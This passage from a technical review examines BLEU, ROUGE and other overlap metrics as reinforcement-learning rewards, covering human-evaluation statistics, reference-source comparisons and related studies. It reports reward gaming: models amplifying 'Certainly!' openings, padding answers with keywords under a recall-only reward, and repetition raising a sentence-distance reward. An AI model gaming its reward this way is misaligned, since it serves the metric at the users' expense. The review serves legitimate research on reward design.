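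Some answers probably never ended properly. During training, the references and answers had at most 512 tokens, but the smaller Qwen model trained on BLEU averaged 1,177 tokens on one benchmark. After one pass of maximum-likelihood training, it averaged 1,587.

After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%. After training with the reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!", which began 70.6% of the smaller model's answers and 35.2% of the larger one's. "Certainly!" appears in fewer than 1% of the references, so the models did not learn it by matching them. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency from pretraining. This fits how GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit. If answers that begin with "Certainly!" are more likely to stay on topic, training reinforces the opening along with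 the rest of the answer, and one unmatched word hardly lowers BLEU.

The BLEU-trained model also did well on a test that extracts factual claims from answers and checks them through web searches. It scored higher than the reward-model version on two sets of questions (89.0 to 87.0 and 54.2 to 50.5) and about the same on the third. But the test does not check whether the claims answer the question. To a question about the oldest living person, the BLEU, reward-model and maximum-likelihood versions all gave the same woman's name, each with a different wrong birth date.

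### Two readers and 120 pairs

For the human evaluation, two of the paper's authors compared answers from the larger Qwen model trained on BLEU with answers from the same model trained with the reward model. They judged 120 pairs, 30 from each benchmark, without knowing which model had written which answer. Neither had seen any of the models' outputs before. Openings such as "Certainly!" had been removed because they would have revealed which model wrote the answer, so the two did not judge this habit.

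One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other annotator did so in 52.5%. Both figures count ties in the BLEU-trained model's favor. If two systems are equally good and a quarter of the comparisons are ties, each will be "at least as good" 62.5% of the time.

In the published results, the reward-model version won 39 comparisons with the first annotator and 57 with the second, 96 in total. Both annotators picked a winner in only 63 of the 120 pairs, so at least 57 of their 240 judgments were ties, which leaves at most 87 wins for the BLEU version. The reward-model version therefore won slightly more often, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

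The annotators' agreement on those 63 pairs was 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each model won about half the time, they chose the same winner in about two thirds of the pairs. The 63 pairs exclude those that either annotator called a tie, which were probably harder to judge.

The result supports the claim that readers see no large difference between the two trained models. The annotators saw no answers from the base model or the maximum-likelihood model, so the result does not show how the two models compare with either. Only the LLM judge measured the gain over the base model. A large part of that gain is probably real, since readers who asked for headlines would be unlikely to prefer a programming exercise.

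### Why BLEU worked here

Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, high-quality synthetic references and better training algorithms for their success with BLEU where earlier attempts had failed. They did not test whether the choice of algorithm mattered, since all their reinforcement learning used GRPO.

The evidence on base models is mixed. The larger Qwen model gained far more than the smaller one, which supports their explanation. But most earlier summarizers had already been trained by maximum likelihood on their references, so reinforcement learning could only improve on that. The Qwen base models had no such training and had to learn the task itself from BLEU. Good references were not enough to make BLEU useful when Jiang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. Training on BLEU lowered its average from 40.9 to 39.4, while training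 with the reward model raised it to 44.3.

Chang and colleagues did test the references. They trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources.

| Source of the references | Average length (tokens) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (people and models) | not reported | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | not reported | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
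| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | not reported | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

References from a small Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's, but training with Gemini's left the trained model's performance roughly unchanged. This may be because Gemini's average reference was longer than the 512 tokens the model could write during training, so BLEU's penalty for short answers would have favored answers that ran to the limit and were cut off.

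References that agreed better with users in the Chatbot Arena test also tended to produce better models, but the correlation was only 0.34 and, with five models writing the references, could easily be due to chance. Chang and colleagues did not train on references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the weakest writer in the agreement test, so we don't know how bad references can be before training fails.

Overlap with the wrong text is useless. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tested scoring answers by their overlap with the instruction, so an answer that copied the instruction would get a perfect score. On two of four benchmarks, selecting the best of N answers by this score gave worse results as N grew.

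A model's own samples can serve as references, however. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) rewarded each news summary for its BLEURT similarity to the other summaries in its GRPO group. Llama's ROUGE-L against the human-written references rose from 0.362 to 0.410, although training never used those references. With a random reward, it fell to 0.329 instead. The BLEURT reward favors typical summaries, which may be enough to raise ROUGE. Ichihara and colleagues left human evaluation to future work.

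### Each reward favors its own metric

The metric that agrees best with people is not necessarily the best reward. In the Chatbot Arena test, combining BLEU with a reward model matched users' choices better than either did alone. But when used as a reward on 1,000 prompts, the combination scored 43.9, while BLEU alone scored 45.3. With five references per prompt, BERTScore and BLEU both scored 44.2, and a blend of BLEU and ROUGE-L scored 41.6. Chang and colleagues did not train on ROUGE-L alone.

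Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) compared overlap scores more systematically in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about audiobook recordings, using a different score as the reward each time.

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 40.88 | 65.13 | 49.07 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
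| BLEU reward | **44.90** | 68.56 | 53.35 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-1 reward | 38.81 | **68.87** | 53.45 | 64.76 | 60.65 |
| ROUGE-2 reward | 37.82 | 68.59 | **54.15** | 65.27 | 58.87 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 68.68 | 53.84 | **65.44** | 59.27 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 66.99 | 51.74 | 62.63 | **70.25** |

Each reward produced the best result on its own metric, usually at the expense of others. Compared with the BLEU reward, the ROUGE-L reward gained 0.56 points on ROUGE-L but lost almost 7 on BLEU and more than 9 on METEOR. The BLEU reward came close to the best result on every metric, and Elmakies and colleagues conclude that it is the best overall choice.

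The ROUGE-trained models may have written answers that were too short. At a ROUGE-1 of 0.69, adding a word raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is above 34%, a much higher threshold than for the summarizers in earlier experiments. Leaving out uncertain words would lower BLEU, which penalizes short outputs, and METEOR, which gives recall more weight than precision. Elmakies and colleagues do not report answer lengths, and no readers rated the answers.

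Translation studies show the same pattern. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a BLEU reward did not produce the largest COMET gain. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026), a system trained on COMET and LLM judges had lower BLEU than systems trained by maximum likelihood. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that rewards and evaluation metrics should not replace each other, because a measure is no longer a good one once it becomes a target.

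BLEU is unsuitable for some tasks. *Med-U1* (2025), a study of medical question answering, gives the example of a model that answered "6:01" when the reference was a 20-word sentence ending in "about 6:1", and received a BLEU score of 0.01. *Med-U1* switched to the average of an exact-match score and ROUGE-L. However, ROUGE-L also compares the answer with the whole sentence, so it would have scored this answer nearly as low.

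Jiang and colleagues use a language model to pick keywords from the reference, about 15% of its text, and reward answers that contain them in the same order and about as often. When they rewarded only the share of keywords present, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the result for style checks alone. The model had learned to pad its answers to fit in more keywords, which a reward based only on recall does not penalize.

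Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't necessarily discourage repetition either. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, trained models to write chest X-ray reports by comparing whole sentences with those of the reference. Their main reward rises as two averages fall: the distance from each output sentence to the closest reference sentence, and the distance from each reference sentence to the closest output sentence. This reward beat maximum-likelihood training and an exact-match reward on three automatic metrics. But repetition can increase it. If a report has two sentences at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 from their closest reference sentences, the average is 0.2, and repeating the first sentence in slightly different words lowers it to about 0.17.
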